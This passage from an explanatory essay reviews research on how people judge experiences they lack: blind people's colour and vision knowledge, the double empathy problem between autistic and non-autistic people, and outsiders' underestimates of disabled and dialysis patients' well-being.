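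Blind people do memorise some colour facts but sometimes make little use of them, which comes closer to what Locke had in mind. Most know that school buses are yellow, for example, which they could hardly work out. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a 2007 study by Connolly and others in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups.

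Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, extended the work to how many colours an object has, which people rarely discuss. Nineteen blind and 59 sighted adults estimated this for 60 manufactured objects in matched pairs, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers. On average, a blind person's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for another sighted person's. Both groups gave higher estimates when colour would serve the object's purpose.

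Blind and sighted participants' explanations suggest that they reached similar answers in different ways. One sighted participant relied on memory, saying of fairy tale books, "The ones we own are colorful." A blind participant reasoned about what the maker wanted, saying that such books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. Memory does seem to add something, because the two groups agreed less on *how much* more colourful one member of a pair was (0.51, against 0.86 between two sighted samples).

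Novelty alone cannot explain why Danziger's patients had most trouble with unfamiliar accidents, because the blind participants did well with unfamiliar objects. Someone who lacks an experience does not always go wrong where testimony runs out. A general principle applies to unfamiliar fruit as well as familiar fruit, but how much a particular fall hurts is a question of degree, and no principle that people pass on in conversation answers it precisely.

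### What other people can see

In *Intuitive Theory of Vision in Congenitally Blind and Sighted Adults*, Wang, Musz and colleagues (2024) read short stories to 20 blind and 40 sighted adults. In each story, someone glanced or stared at another person who was right next to them, across the street or at the far end of the block. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely the observer was to have noticed features of different sizes, from a pea-sized mole to a T-shirt.

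Everyone understood that features are harder to see from further away, in a quick glance, or when they are small. To compare the groups more exactly, the researchers fitted a model in which visibility is proportional to distance raised to one power times size raised to another, adjusted for how long the observer looks. If the power for distance is 0, distance makes no difference, and the more negative it is, the faster visibility drops with distance.

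The fitted power for distance was −0.36 in sighted people of similar age and education to the blind group, −0.26 in a younger sighted group and −0.12 in the blind group. The researchers took the other side of the street to be 25 times as far away as "right next to". On these figures, something across the street would be 31% as visible as it is right next to the viewer according to the first sighted group, 43% according to the younger one and 68% according to the blind group. Blind participants also gave size less weight. The two sighted groups also differed from each other, so blindness may not account for the whole gap.

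Blind people knew that distance and size affect seeing, but they thought sight reveals more than sighted people think it does. Wang and colleagues suggest that language teaches people how such factors affect seeing, and that sighted people then use their own experience to adjust their estimates of how much. This is plausible, since speakers say "far away" much more often than they give a figure in metres. However, nobody tested what real observers notice at these distances. The sighted participants' ratings are the standard only because sighted people have had practice at seeing, and those ratings could be wrong too.

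The results also count against the idea that simulation is the only way people can judge what others see. A sighted participant could have imagined looking across a street, but a blind participant had no visual memory to replay. She could reason from hearing, where distance also matters, but hearing has no equivalent for the size of a mole.

Brain imaging supports the same conclusion. In *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases of theory of mind*, Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009) scanned blind and sighted adults as they followed stories about what people believed. Sighted people use a consistent set of brain regions for theory of mind (reasoning about other people's mental states), including the temporoparietal junction, above and behind the ear. Blind adults used the same regions, and their responses were similar to sighted people's even when a character's belief came from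 something the character had seen. In *Thinking about Seeing*, Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe (2014) found that patterns of activity in the temporoparietal junction differ according to how a character came to know something, in blind as well as sighted people.

If sighted people understood others' seeing by replaying their own visual experiences, we would expect blind people to rely on a different network. But these regions responded more to stories about beliefs than to stories about bodily sensations, so the finding concerns how people understand that a woman knows the bus has gone because she saw it leave, not how they understand what the bus looked like to her. The finding also does not show how the network develops. MIT News reported that genes might determine it, or that it might depend on other experience, such as language.

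Research on children suggests that language plays a part in understanding other people's beliefs. A false-belief task tests whether a child understands that someone can believe something untrue, for example because an object was moved while that person was away. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, gave such tasks to 7- to 10-year-olds. The 23 who were totally blind scored lower than the 60 sighted children, and the size of the gap depended on verbal ability. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* reports no delay on verbal tasks, but many of the children in its sample were older, so it could have missed an early delay. The findings may conflict partly because the children differed. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* cites evidence that delays mostly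 affect children whose blindness has a neural cause.

The same paper points out that laboratory stories give the relevant information in words. In a live conversation, a sighted listener also sees a raised eyebrow or a glance at the clock, and it is unclear how well blind people manage without these cues.

### What is still missing

None of this research suggests that blind participants know what colour is like. They are the closest real people to Jackson's Mary, and similarity ratings would not show whether a person in either group has that knowledge. Bedny and colleagues quote the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, who observed that people easily report that orange is closer to red than to blue, but can say nothing significant about the experience of orange. Because sighted people cannot describe that experience, blind people cannot learn what it is like from them.

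Some associations with colour are also weaker in blind people. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who became blind early in life tend to think of red as heavier than yellow, but to a lesser extent than sighted people do. Blind people seem to learn even this odd association through language, though seeing colours probably strengthens it.

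Ibn Tufayl's story was too optimistic about how accurately blind people know what things look like, since many of the blind participants were wrong about hippos. But the man in his story still experienced two changes when he gained sight, "first the daybreak on a new visual world, and second, his great joy".

Ordinary conversation seems to need little of this missing knowledge. Blind people talk much as sighted people do. *The Understanding of Visual Metaphors by the Congenitally Blind* (Minervino, Martín and colleagues, 2018) reviews the few earlier studies, which found that blind people understood metaphors as well as sighted people. A woman blind from birth cannot fetch "the red folder" from a pile unless it has a label. But neither can a man who lost his sight at forty and remembers red well, so her difficulty comes from being unable to see the folder, not from never having seen red.

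A better example of what she misses is two painters discussing whether a particular red is too harsh. She could follow the argument and learn which reds critics call harsh, but she could not form her own opinion of a new one.

Colour also affects how people judge one another. A guest who wears bright red to a funeral may offend the family, and a blind mourner who hears about it can see why, because the guest broke a custom. Judging what others can see probably matters more. Suppose a driver says he did not notice a child at the far end of the block. If blind people tend to overestimate what sight reveals, a blind juror might be too quick to disbelieve him. She could correct this without knowing what seeing is like if an expert told the jury at what distance drivers usually notice a child.

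Pain may differ from colour because the duty not to hurt people depends on pain being bad, which Kahane claims a person discovers by feeling it, whereas hardly any duty depends on how red looks. The nearest equivalent for sight is judging how much someone loses when she loses it. If a painter lost her colour vision through a surgeon's mistake and sued, Ibn Tufayl's man, as a juror who was still blind, might have set the damages too low because he did not yet know the joy that colour would bring him. He could have asked the painter what she had lost, but a sighted juror who had never painted would have needed to ask her too.

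## Misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people

Autism is a lifelong condition that doctors diagnose from differences in social communication, repetitive behaviour and unusual responses to sensation. People born unable to feel pain or see lack a sensation that almost everyone around them has, but autistic and non-autistic people have mostly had the same feelings, such as happiness, fear and grief. They often show these feelings differently, and a room that is pleasant for one may be unbearably loud for the other. When they misread each other, each has usually had the feeling in question, but not in the way the other has. Researchers disagree about which of them is making the mistake.

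### From mindblindness to double empathy

For a long time, most psychologists attributed misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people to the autistic person. They held that autistic people have an impaired theory of mind, or ability to reason about other people's mental states. Some called the impairment "mindblindness". Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, collect passages in which researchers described the impairment as "universal" among autistic people.

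There was evidence for this view. Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024), in *Do you feel me?*, cite a systematic review in which autistic people did much worse than non-autistic people on tests of what others think, although critics have found many flaws in the underlying studies. It is less clear whether autistic people share others' feelings less, because some studies have found that they do, some that they share them more, and some no difference. The strong claim has not held up well. *The social self*, a recent review, reports that researchers cannot generally confirm an impairment unique to autistic people.

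Milton (2012), in *On the ontological status of autism*, argued that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, and called this the double empathy problem. Milton, who is autistic, wrote that non-autistic people's attempts to empathise with an autistic person are "often wildly inaccurate", and that the autistic person may find them intrusive. In his account, two people with very different outlooks have trouble understanding each other, and the trouble grows with the difference. His definition refers to "differently disposed social actors", so it could also cover people from distant cultures, or a person and an AI system. According to The Transmitter's *Double empathy, explained*, autistic activists such as Jim Sinclair had made similar arguments since the 1990s.

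Milton's paper is a short theoretical essay with no data, but it suggests three predictions: non-autistic people misread autistic people, autistic people understand each other well, and mixed pairs do worst. Comparing pairs is the best way to decide between Milton's view and the older view that autistic people lack a skill. If they lack a skill, autistic pairs should do worst, and mixed pairs should fall somewhere between them and non-autistic pairs. If the trouble comes from the difference between the two people, mixed pairs should do worst. Evidence that non-autistic people misread autistic people fits both views, because a defender of the older view can say that autistic people's feelings are harder for anyone to read.

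### How well non-autistic people read autistic people

Cheang and colleagues describe two experiments from 2016 that reversed the usual test by measuring how well non-autistic people read autistic people. Sheppard and colleagues filmed autistic and non-autistic people reacting to a joke, a story, compliments or being kept waiting. Non-autistic observers watched the clips without sound and tried to identify which of the four had caused each reaction. They found this harder when the person was autistic, even though they rated the autistic people as just as expressive as the non-autistic people in three of the four situations.

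Psychologists have long tested people by showing them short animations of two interacting triangles and asking what the triangles were thinking or feeling. Autistic people have usually scored lower than non-autistic people. *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* explains that non-autistic experimenters had made the animations, and that an answer counted as appropriate if it agreed with the word the animation was meant to depict. Edey and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic adults to make their own animations, in which one triangle coaxed, mocked, seduced or surprised the other, and then to interpret animations by both groups. Autistic participants struggled with the non-autistic animations, as in earlier studies, but non-autistic participants also did worse with autistic people's animations than with those by other non-autistic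 people. *Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person* quotes Edey and colleagues' conclusion that "Typical adults exhibit mind-blindness towards those with autism."

People who are hard to read seem to be liked less. Alkhaldi, Sheppard and Mitchell (2019), in *Is There a Link Between Autistic People Being Perceived Unfavorably*, showed Sheppard's films to new groups of non-autistic people, who rated the autistic people less favourably than the non-autistic ones. The harder someone had been to read, the less favourable the ratings were (correlations of 0.58 and 0.63 in two studies), whether or not that person was autistic. Perhaps people dislike those they cannot read, or something else, such as an awkward manner, could make someone both harder to read and less liked.

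Cheang and colleagues also ran their own test of empathic accuracy. They showed 81 people from the general population ten clips of two autistic and two non-autistic narrators describing events that had made them angry, frightened, happy or sad, or that were neutral. Viewers did not know who was autistic. They rated from moment to moment how strongly the narrator was feeling, and their score was the correlation between these ratings and the narrator's own. For sadness, the average score was 0.91 with non-autistic narrators and 0.86 with autistic ones. For happiness, it was 0.87 and 0.78. There was no reliable difference for anger, fear or the neutral event. Although viewers read the autistic narrators slightly less accurately, they reported stronger sensations in their own bodies while watching them.

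These differences are small and depend heavily on the choice of clips. With ten clips covering five kinds of event and two kinds of narrator, each comparison seems to rest on one clip per kind of narrator. If the autistic narrator who told the happy story was a quiet person, viewers would have scored lower for reasons that had little to do with autism. This problem would remain with more viewers, but filming more narrators would solve it.

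The researchers had also predicted that viewers who scored higher on a questionnaire about autistic traits would do relatively better with autistic narrators. These viewers did not, although the high and low groups each had only about 20 people.

### How well autistic people read each other

The evidence that autistic people read one another well is mixed. In Edey and colleagues' experiment, autistic participants did no better with autistic people's animations than with non-autistic people's. Cheang and colleagues describe a study of photographed faces in which non-autistic observers recognised autistic people's expressions less well than non-autistic people's, and autistic observers were just as poor at recognising autistic people's expressions. This would fit with some autistic expressions being hard for anyone to read. However, *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic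 people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of movement in which each group predicted its own members' actions more accurately than the other group's.

If people understand others by simulating them, autistic people should best understand those whose minds work like theirs, whereas if they rely on inference, it matters more whom they have spent time with. *The social self* describes a version of the inference account in which people learn from experience how traits go together and use this to work out what a particular person is thinking.

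Autistic and non-autistic people both learn how feelings show mainly from non-autistic people, since most of an autistic person's family, classmates and colleagues are probably not autistic. But an autistic person can also learn from herself, so she might read both groups about equally well, while a non-autistic person should read his own group better. Edey and colleagues found this pattern, so their result fits inference a little better than simulation. Milton makes the related point that many autistic people understand non-autistic society better than non-autistic people understand them, perhaps because they have to in order to get by.

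### A story about a bear

Researchers have compared pairs directly using a version of the children's game in which a message passes from one person to the next. For *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020), Crompton, Ropar and colleagues divided 72 adults into nine chains of eight. Three chains were all autistic, three were all non-autistic, and three alternated. A researcher read a surreal story about a bear to the first person, who told it to the second, and so on. The researchers counted how many of the story's 30 details each person passed on.

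Non-autistic chains averaged 12.4 details, autistic chains 13.0 and mixed chains 8.9. Participants also rated how easy, enjoyable, successful, friendly and awkward each encounter was, and the researchers summed these ratings to measure rapport. Rapport was clearly lower in the mixed chains than in the non-autistic ones. Participants in autistic chains reported more rapport than those in mixed chains with the person who told them the story, but not with the person they told it to.

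This result is just what Milton's view predicts, and other writers often cite it. But most of the gap between the mixed and non-autistic chains was already there at the first person. The regression that Crompton and colleagues report implies that the first person passed on about 20 details in the non-autistic chains and about 14.5 in the mixed ones. By the eighth person, the figures were about 5 and 3.5. The paper describes the mixed chains as losing details faster, but by its own figures they lost fewer per person, about 1.6 against 2.2 in the non-autistic chains, because they had fewer to lose.

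The first person in every mixed chain was non-autistic and told the story to an autistic listener. Crompton and colleagues suggest that these first tellers may have been anxious, or may have simplified the story to be helpful. However, there were only three of them, and they may just have had poorer memories. When the researchers counted each person's details as a share of what the first person had passed on, a smaller gap remained (52% in the mixed chains, 59% in the non-autistic and 64% in the autistic). The analysis also treated the 72 people as independent. But nobody can pass on a detail that the previous person left out, so in effect the study compared three chains with three others.

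The same group then ran a much larger study as a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected any data. Crompton and colleagues tested 311 people, 154 of them autistic, in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. Each chain of six people passed on a fictional story and a factual text. Half of the mixed chains began with an autistic person. The researchers told about two-thirds of participants whether the others in their chain were autistic. Their analysis accounted for the fact that results from people in the same chain are not independent.

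The earlier finding that mixed chains passed on fewer details did not replicate, and this time they passed on about as much as the others. The results for the fictional story were about eight times more likely if the type of chain made no difference than if it did, and the results for the factual text were 125 times more likely. Unexpectedly, autistic chains lost details of the fictional story somewhat faster than non-autistic chains, losing about three more details out of 30 between the first person and the sixth. The older view predicts a difference in this direction, but the effect was small and only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.042).

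The rapport results replicated in part. On a scale from 0 to 500, storytellers in non-autistic chains rated rapport about 36 points higher than those in mixed chains, and listeners rated it about 22 points higher. But people in autistic chains reported hardly any more rapport than those in mixed chains, with differences of about 2 points. These figures do not show that autistic people particularly enjoyed talking to other autistic people, as the discussion section claims.

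Mixing autistic and non-autistic people may still have lowered ratings. Half the members of the mixed chains were autistic, so if autistic people simply gave lower ratings, or received lower ratings from everyone, the mixed chains should have scored about halfway between the autistic and non-autistic chains. Instead, they scored as low as the autistic chains. For people telling the story, the mixed chains' ratings were about 19 points below the halfway mark, a gap that is suggestive but too small to be sure of.

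Crompton and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the different results is that the new participants varied more in age, gender, ethnicity and IQ, which may have mattered more than whether they were autistic. They also suggest that younger autistic participants may have been masking, or hiding their autistic traits to fit in. Either could be true, but the simplest explanation is that the original gap was partly chance and partly an effect of who began the mixed chains. The researchers list several changes to the method and say that none should have affected one type of chain more than another, but they leave out the change in who began the mixed chains, which could have done so.

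Neuroscience News' *Autistic and Non-Autistic People Communicate Equally Effectively* reprints the university's press release, which says that the findings "confirm similar findings from a previous smaller study". They do confirm that autistic chains did about as well as non-autistic ones, but not that mixed chains did poorly, which was the main reason for thinking that difference itself causes misunderstanding.

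Passing on a story about a bear is different from understanding how someone feels. The 2020 researchers chose a story without inherently social content. Someone could repeat it perfectly without noticing that the listener was close to tears.

### Ten storytellers

In the preprint of *Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People* (Rum, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), 141 autistic and 94 non-autistic people each watched two filmed stories, one from the life of an autistic adult and one from the life of a non-autistic adult. There were five storytellers in each group. Participants continuously rated how positive or negative the storyteller was feeling, as well as 12 particular emotions. The researchers compared these ratings with the storytellers' own.

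In August 2026, the Hebrew University announced the same study in Steigman's *When We Misread Autistic People*. The announcement refers to a paper in *Molecular Autism* with the same title as the preprint, and names Yonat Rum as the lead researcher. The preprint, the paper and the announcement are therefore one piece of evidence. One of Rum's co-authors is Simon Baron-Cohen, a well-known proponent of the older view.

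Autistic and non-autistic raters were about equally accurate, which is evidence against the older view. But raters were also about as accurate with autistic storytellers as with non-autistic ones, so the study did not find the misreading that Sheppard, Edey and Cheang had reported. Autistic raters did slightly better than non-autistic raters with autistic storytellers, but the difference was very small (*d* = 0.13) and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.059). The announcement's title suggests that people misread autistic people because of a mismatch, but these results do not support that.

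The study used more storytellers than Cheang and colleagues did, so its result depends less on one or two of them. But each participant saw only two stories, which gives a noisy measure of any one person's accuracy. The autistic participants were also volunteers from a research database, so they may not represent autistic people who need more support.

Participants' ratings of their own empathy differed much more between the groups than their accuracy did. Non-autistic raters reported feeling more empathy for the storytellers (*d* = 0.67), so a typical non-autistic rater rated her empathy higher than about 75% of the autistic raters rated theirs. Rum and colleagues suggest that autistic people may underestimate their ability. Non-autistic people could also be overestimating theirs, or both groups could have been describing how moved they felt rather than how accurate they were. In any of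 these cases, a self-report questionnaire would have found a large gap where the test found almost none. In their written comments, autistic participants described the difficulty of working out what someone felt, while non-autistic participants mostly commented on the design of the task. People who find a task effortful may well rate themselves as worse at it, even when they get the same answers.

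### Trouble naming one's own feelings

Some of the difficulty that researchers have attributed to autism may come from alexithymia. *Furthering the multi-route model of alexithymia* (Lee, 2024) defines it as difficulty identifying and describing one's feelings, together with a tendency to focus attention outward. Someone with alexithymia may know that her heart is racing but not whether she is angry, anxious or excited. PsyPost's *Sensory issues in autism may stem from co-occurring emotional blindness* reports that alexithymia is much more common among autistic people than in the general population, but that it also occurs with many other conditions and many autistic people do not have it. *Alexithymia and autistic traits as contributing factors to empathy difficulties* (Speyer, Brown and colleagues, 2021) cites recent evidence that alexithymia, not autism, causes the empathy difficulties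 that researchers have found in autistic people.

A person who is often unsure which emotion she is feeling may also have trouble recognising emotions in others. On the simulation account, she understands a friend's anger partly by feeling something like it, so she also has to recognise that feeling as anger. On the inference account, her uncertainty about her own emotions would have given her fewer chances to learn which looks and situations go with which emotion. Either way, the problem would lie in one person's mind, as the older view held, but it would not be part of autism.

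The alexithymia explanation and Milton's make different predictions. If alexithymia is the cause, autistic people without it should read emotions as well as anyone, non-autistic people with it should read them badly, and it should matter little whose emotions they are reading. If the cause is the difference between autistic and non-autistic people, accuracy should depend on who is reading whom, even among people who can name their own feelings well. Both explanations could be right, for different people or for the same person. A study could separate the two by measuring alexithymia in every participant and having each one read the emotions of both autistic and non-autistic people. If a study doesn't measure alexithymia, an autistic group may do badly only because it includes more people with alexithymia.

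Alexithymia can also distort the measure of accuracy. In tests such as those by Cheang and Rum, the correct answer is whatever the person in the film said she felt. Suppose that viewers' ratings correlate at 0.96 with a narrator's real feelings, and that her own ratings correlate with them at 0.95. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the viewers' score will be 0.96 × 0.95, or about 0.91. If another narrator is less sure what she feels, and her ratings correlate with her feelings at only 0.90, the viewers' score falls to about 0.86 even though they read her just as well. For sadness, Cheang and colleagues found scores of 0.91 with non-autistic narrators and 0.86 with autistic ones. The other figures are invented, so the example does not show that alexithymia caused the gap, but a modest amount of it in one of the two autistic narrators could have.

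### The dispute over the theory

Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024) give the most detailed critique of the double empathy problem in *The double empathy problem*. They call it a striking example of a weak "derivation chain", the steps that lead from a theory to a prediction and then to data. They argue that its supporters have never clearly defined empathy, so researchers use one name for different things and different names for the same thing. In a plainer account for The Conversation, *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us?*, they say that many studies of double empathy do not measure empathy, that others did not set out to test the theory, and that much of the evidence is self-reported. They add that similarity does not guarantee empathy, since people can feel a great deal for refugees from a distant war.

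The complaint about names is fair, because these studies tested different abilities. Sheppard's observers had to explain a reaction by working out what had caused it. Edey's participants had to recognise a state, and Cheang's and Rum's had to estimate how strong it was from moment to moment. The chains of storytellers did none of these things. A finding about one ability may not hold for another, yet supporters of the theory have often cited all of these studies together. But the refugee example is about concern, while Milton's claim is mainly about understanding, and someone may give generously to refugees with little idea of what they most need.

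*In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* (Bollen and van Grunsven, 2025) replies that the critics apply a double standard. A review by Bollen found 31 different conceptions of empathy in autism research, so the older view has the same problem. The usual measures also treat non-autistic behaviour, such as making eye contact, as the sign of empathy, so an autistic person who looks at the floor while listening carefully to a friend would score badly. Bollen and van Grunsven note that Livingston and colleagues also accept the evidence that non-autistic people have trouble empathising with autistic people.

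Their defence of the claim that autistic people understand each other well is weaker. Some studies have found that autistic people have difficulty understanding each other. Bollen and van Grunsven answer that autistic people grow up with non-autistic norms, often mask, and get little practice at understanding one another. This may be true, but if good understanding between autistic people supports the theory and poor understanding does not count against it, then no result could challenge the theory. They could make it testable by predicting, for example, that autistic people with many autistic friends will understand autistic strangers better than those with none.

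They also argue that empathy may be too complex to measure in numbers and that testimony should count as evidence, citing autistic people's reports that exchanges with other autistic people can "flow freely and easily". Such reports are good evidence that people feel at ease. The rapport ratings in the larger chain study do not refute them, because the researchers put strangers together, whereas people choose their friends. However, two people can feel understood in a conversation and still each misunderstand what the other meant.

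Their last argument is that if neither theory is well supported, people should choose the more respectful one on ethical grounds. They say the belief that autistic people lack empathy has encouraged others to see them as less than fully human, and has helped to justify intensive therapies that aim to correct their behaviour. This is a good reason to stop describing autistic people as mindblind, especially since the evidence for a universal impairment is poor. But it is not evidence that mixed pairs understand each other worst.

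The critics worry that overstating the misunderstanding could also do harm. They report that some researchers and doctors have begun to claim that health professionals are generally unable to understand patients with social difficulties. A doctor who believed this might stop trying to understand her autistic patients. The evidence does not support so strong a claim. Viewers in Cheang's test, who had no training and did not know who was autistic, still tracked an autistic narrator's sadness at 0.86.

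### Unnoticed errors and the standard of accuracy

Even if autistic and non-autistic people misread each other equally often, autistic people would notice it more, because most of the people they meet are non-autistic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 50 is autistic, and that everyone reads members of their own group correctly 90% of the time and members of the other group 60% of the time. A non-autistic person who meets people at random will be wrong in about 11 encounters out of 100, and fewer than one of those errors will involve an autistic person. An autistic person will be wrong in about 39. He and the people he meets will have good reason to notice that he often misunderstands others, while the non-autistic person can reasonably think she is a good judge of them.

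Milton says that misunderstandings between the two groups are a common experience for autistic people but unusual, and therefore more jarring, for non-autistic people. He thinks non-autistic people often restore their confidence by labeling the other person, which places the fault on that person. He adds that they have little need to understand autistic people unless they are close to one.

People are partly aware of the problem. In a survey reported in *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions*, Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson (2023) asked autistic and non-autistic people how well they read others. Both groups thought they were better at reading their own group. But a non-autistic person usually does not know that a colleague is autistic, so she does not know when to doubt her reading. Crompton and colleagues also cite research in which non-autistic people said they had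 been helpful to an autistic person when their behaviour showed no sign of it.

While non-autistic experimenters made every animation in the triangle test, an autistic person's low score looked like a fault in that person. The test could not show that non-autistic people also misread autistic people, because none of the animations were made by autistic people. Researchers would run into a similar problem if they judged rapport by behaviour. *Communication in Autistic Adults* reports that pairs of non-autistic people get on better when they look at each other more and give more small signs of listening, such as nodding or saying "mm". In autistic pairs, less of this went with more rapport, so an observer who counted nods would conclude that two autistic people who were enjoying themselves were getting on badly.

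The usual solution is to treat the person's own report of her state as the standard, as Cheang and Rum did. This works less well for someone who has trouble naming her feelings, but it is still better than relying on how she looks. Suppose an autistic woman comes to an emergency department with severe stomach pain and describes it in a flat voice, without wincing. A nurse who has had plenty of pain herself, and has always winced, may conclude that the pain is mild, and her colleagues may well agree because most of them wince too. If the nurse asks the woman to rate the pain and she answers "nine", the nurse should not lower the figure because the woman isn't wincing.

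## Judging lives very different from one's own

A whole life is harder to judge than a stomach pain, because it includes years of work, sleep, friendship and boredom. Yet people often judge lives they have never lived. A doctor does so when she advises a paralysed man about a risky operation, and so does a health minister who decides which treatments to fund. Researchers mainly study these judgments through disability and long illness, because they can ask people with these conditions how their lives are going and compare the answers with what outsiders expect.

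### The disability paradox

For *The disability paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said that their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would think their daily lives undesirable. Albrecht and Devlieger called this mismatch the disability paradox and concluded that a person's quality of life, whether good or poor, depended on balancing body, mind and spirit and on getting along with the people around them.

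The figure shows that people with serious disabilities often think their lives are good. But nearly half of those in the study did not describe their lives that way, and since everyone in the study was disabled, the figure cannot show whether disabled people fare worse than others on average.

Patients and outsiders can rate the same life very differently. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) cites a 1978 study in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999) reports a far larger gap. Among people paralysed by injuries high in the spine, 86% rated their quality of life as average or better, but only 17% of emergency doctors, nurses and technicians expected it to be that good. Gill helped compile these figures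 for Not Dead Yet, a group that campaigns against assisted suicide, so the group had a reason to choose striking ones. Emergency staff also mostly meet such patients soon after the injury and may never see them a year later.

### The moods of dialysis patients

Riis and his colleagues, including George Loewenstein, who described the hot-cold empathy gap, designed their study to test whether the patients were pretending to feel better than they did, or mostly remembering their good days. Haemodialysis passes a patient's blood through a machine that does the work of the failed kidneys. It usually takes about three hours, three times a week, and patients also have to follow a strict diet.

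For a week, 49 patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education carried a handheld computer. It beeped at random, about once every 90 minutes for most participants, and prompted them to rate their mood just before the beep from very pleasant (2) to very unpleasant (−2). Each person answered about 40 times. Participants didn't have to remember or sum up their week, and it would be hard to keep pretending to feel better than they did at every beep.

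The patients' average mood was 0.70 and the healthy group's was 0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups also did not differ detectably in pain, tiredness or satisfaction with life. The study could reliably detect only mood differences of about 0.23 or more, so the patients may still have been slightly less happy.

The healthy participants then read a description of a dialysis patient's life and estimated what their own mood would be if they lived it. Their average guess was −0.38, on the unpleasant side of neutral, which differed from the patients' measured mood by *d* = 1.7. The patients read the same description and estimated their mood in that life at 0.63, close to the 0.61 they gave for their own typical week, so the description seems to have been fair.

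The healthy group rated their own typical week at 0.67, so they expected dialysis to lower their rating by about 1.05 points. The measured difference between the groups was 0.13. Even if the true difference were at the top of the margin of error, about 0.32, the healthy group would have overestimated the harm more than threefold.

Only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part, and perhaps the most miserable ones refused. Riis and colleagues asked those who refused to rate their mood in a typical week, and the roughly 100 who answered averaged 0.74. This is reassuring, although many of those who did not answer said they were too tired.

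### Why outsiders guess too low

One proposed cause is the focusing illusion, in which people who imagine a change think only about what would change. Someone who imagines dialysis thinks of needles, the machine and the diet. She forgets that she would still spend most of her day on ordinary things like watching television, arguing with her brother and looking forward to the weekend. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, a paper on the well-being of people with severe brain injuries, accepts this explanation. Riis and colleagues are more doubtful and cite two earlier studies, which some of them worked on, as evidence against it.

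The researchers think healthy people underestimate the well-being of dialysis patients mainly because they ignore adaptation. A patient's first weeks on dialysis may be dreadful, but after a year the clinic is part of her routine. An outsider tends to imagine the first weeks and assume the rest would feel the same. Most of the healthy participants were told to imagine that they had been on dialysis for at least a year, and they still guessed far too low.

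Another cause is that the healthy participants also underrated their own moods. At the end of the week they recalled an average mood of 0.60, but their reports when beeped during the week had averaged 0.83. The patients remembered theirs accurately. If healthy people underestimate everyone's mood by the same amount, this could explain about a fifth of the gap between their guess and the patients' mood.

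Some writers doubt there is a paradox to explain. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* describes Koch's suggestion that social support, money, outlook and ways of coping might account for the high ratings. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* says that losing the use of one's legs makes one less healthy, but not necessarily worse off overall. On this view, the ratings are surprising only if one assumes that impairment determines how well a person's life goes.

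But people do not adapt to everything. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, argues that constant pain, fatigue and an inability to communicate get in the way of having good experiences at all. The dialysis patients reported little pain (1.4 on a scale from 0 to 6, against 1.1 in the healthy group), so their condition may have been easier to get used to. Studies of people who become disabled also include some whose well-being fell and stayed low, and the fall tends to be steeper for those who become disabled when young or old than in mid-life. An outsider who had just read about the dialysis patients might therefore make the opposite mistake and assume that a newly disabled neighbour will be fine.

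### What doctors believe

Stigma is a different kind of cause because it affects which facts people look for and whom they believe, as well as what they imagine. *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 714 practising doctors in the United States, 82.4% of whom said that people with significant disability have a little or a lot worse overall quality of life than other people. Only 40.7% were very confident that they could give disabled patients the same quality of care as others, and 56.5% strongly agreed that they welcomed such patients.

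Familiarity with disability seems to have made no difference. Among doctors who had a significant disability themselves or a family member with one, 84.0% thought that disabled people's lives were worse, compared with 81.7% of other doctors. But the survey grouped disabled doctors with doctors who had disabled relatives, and the two groups might well have answered differently.

Iezzoni and colleagues read the result as a sign of bias, and point out that four-fifths of doctors would be unlikely to say the same about patients from ethnic minorities. The comparison is not quite fair, since some disabilities cause pain or exhaustion. The survey also doesn't show that the doctors were wrong. Disabled people's lives could be a little worse on average, since the dialysis data don't rule this out, and the 82.4% includes doctors who answered "a little worse" as well as those who answered "a lot worse".

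Their examples of what doctors *do* are better evidence of error, though the survey did not measure how common such behaviour is. They cite interviews in which disabled patients described doctors who had not offered cervical screening or talked about contraception because they wrongly assumed that disabled women were not sexually active. Other doctors, thinking that a disabled woman with early breast cancer cared little about her appearance, had assumed she would prefer to have the whole breast removed. Some refused patients a local anaesthetic when cutting skin from the lower leg, believing that nobody with a spinal cord injury can feel pain below the injury, and some of these patients were in excruciating pain.

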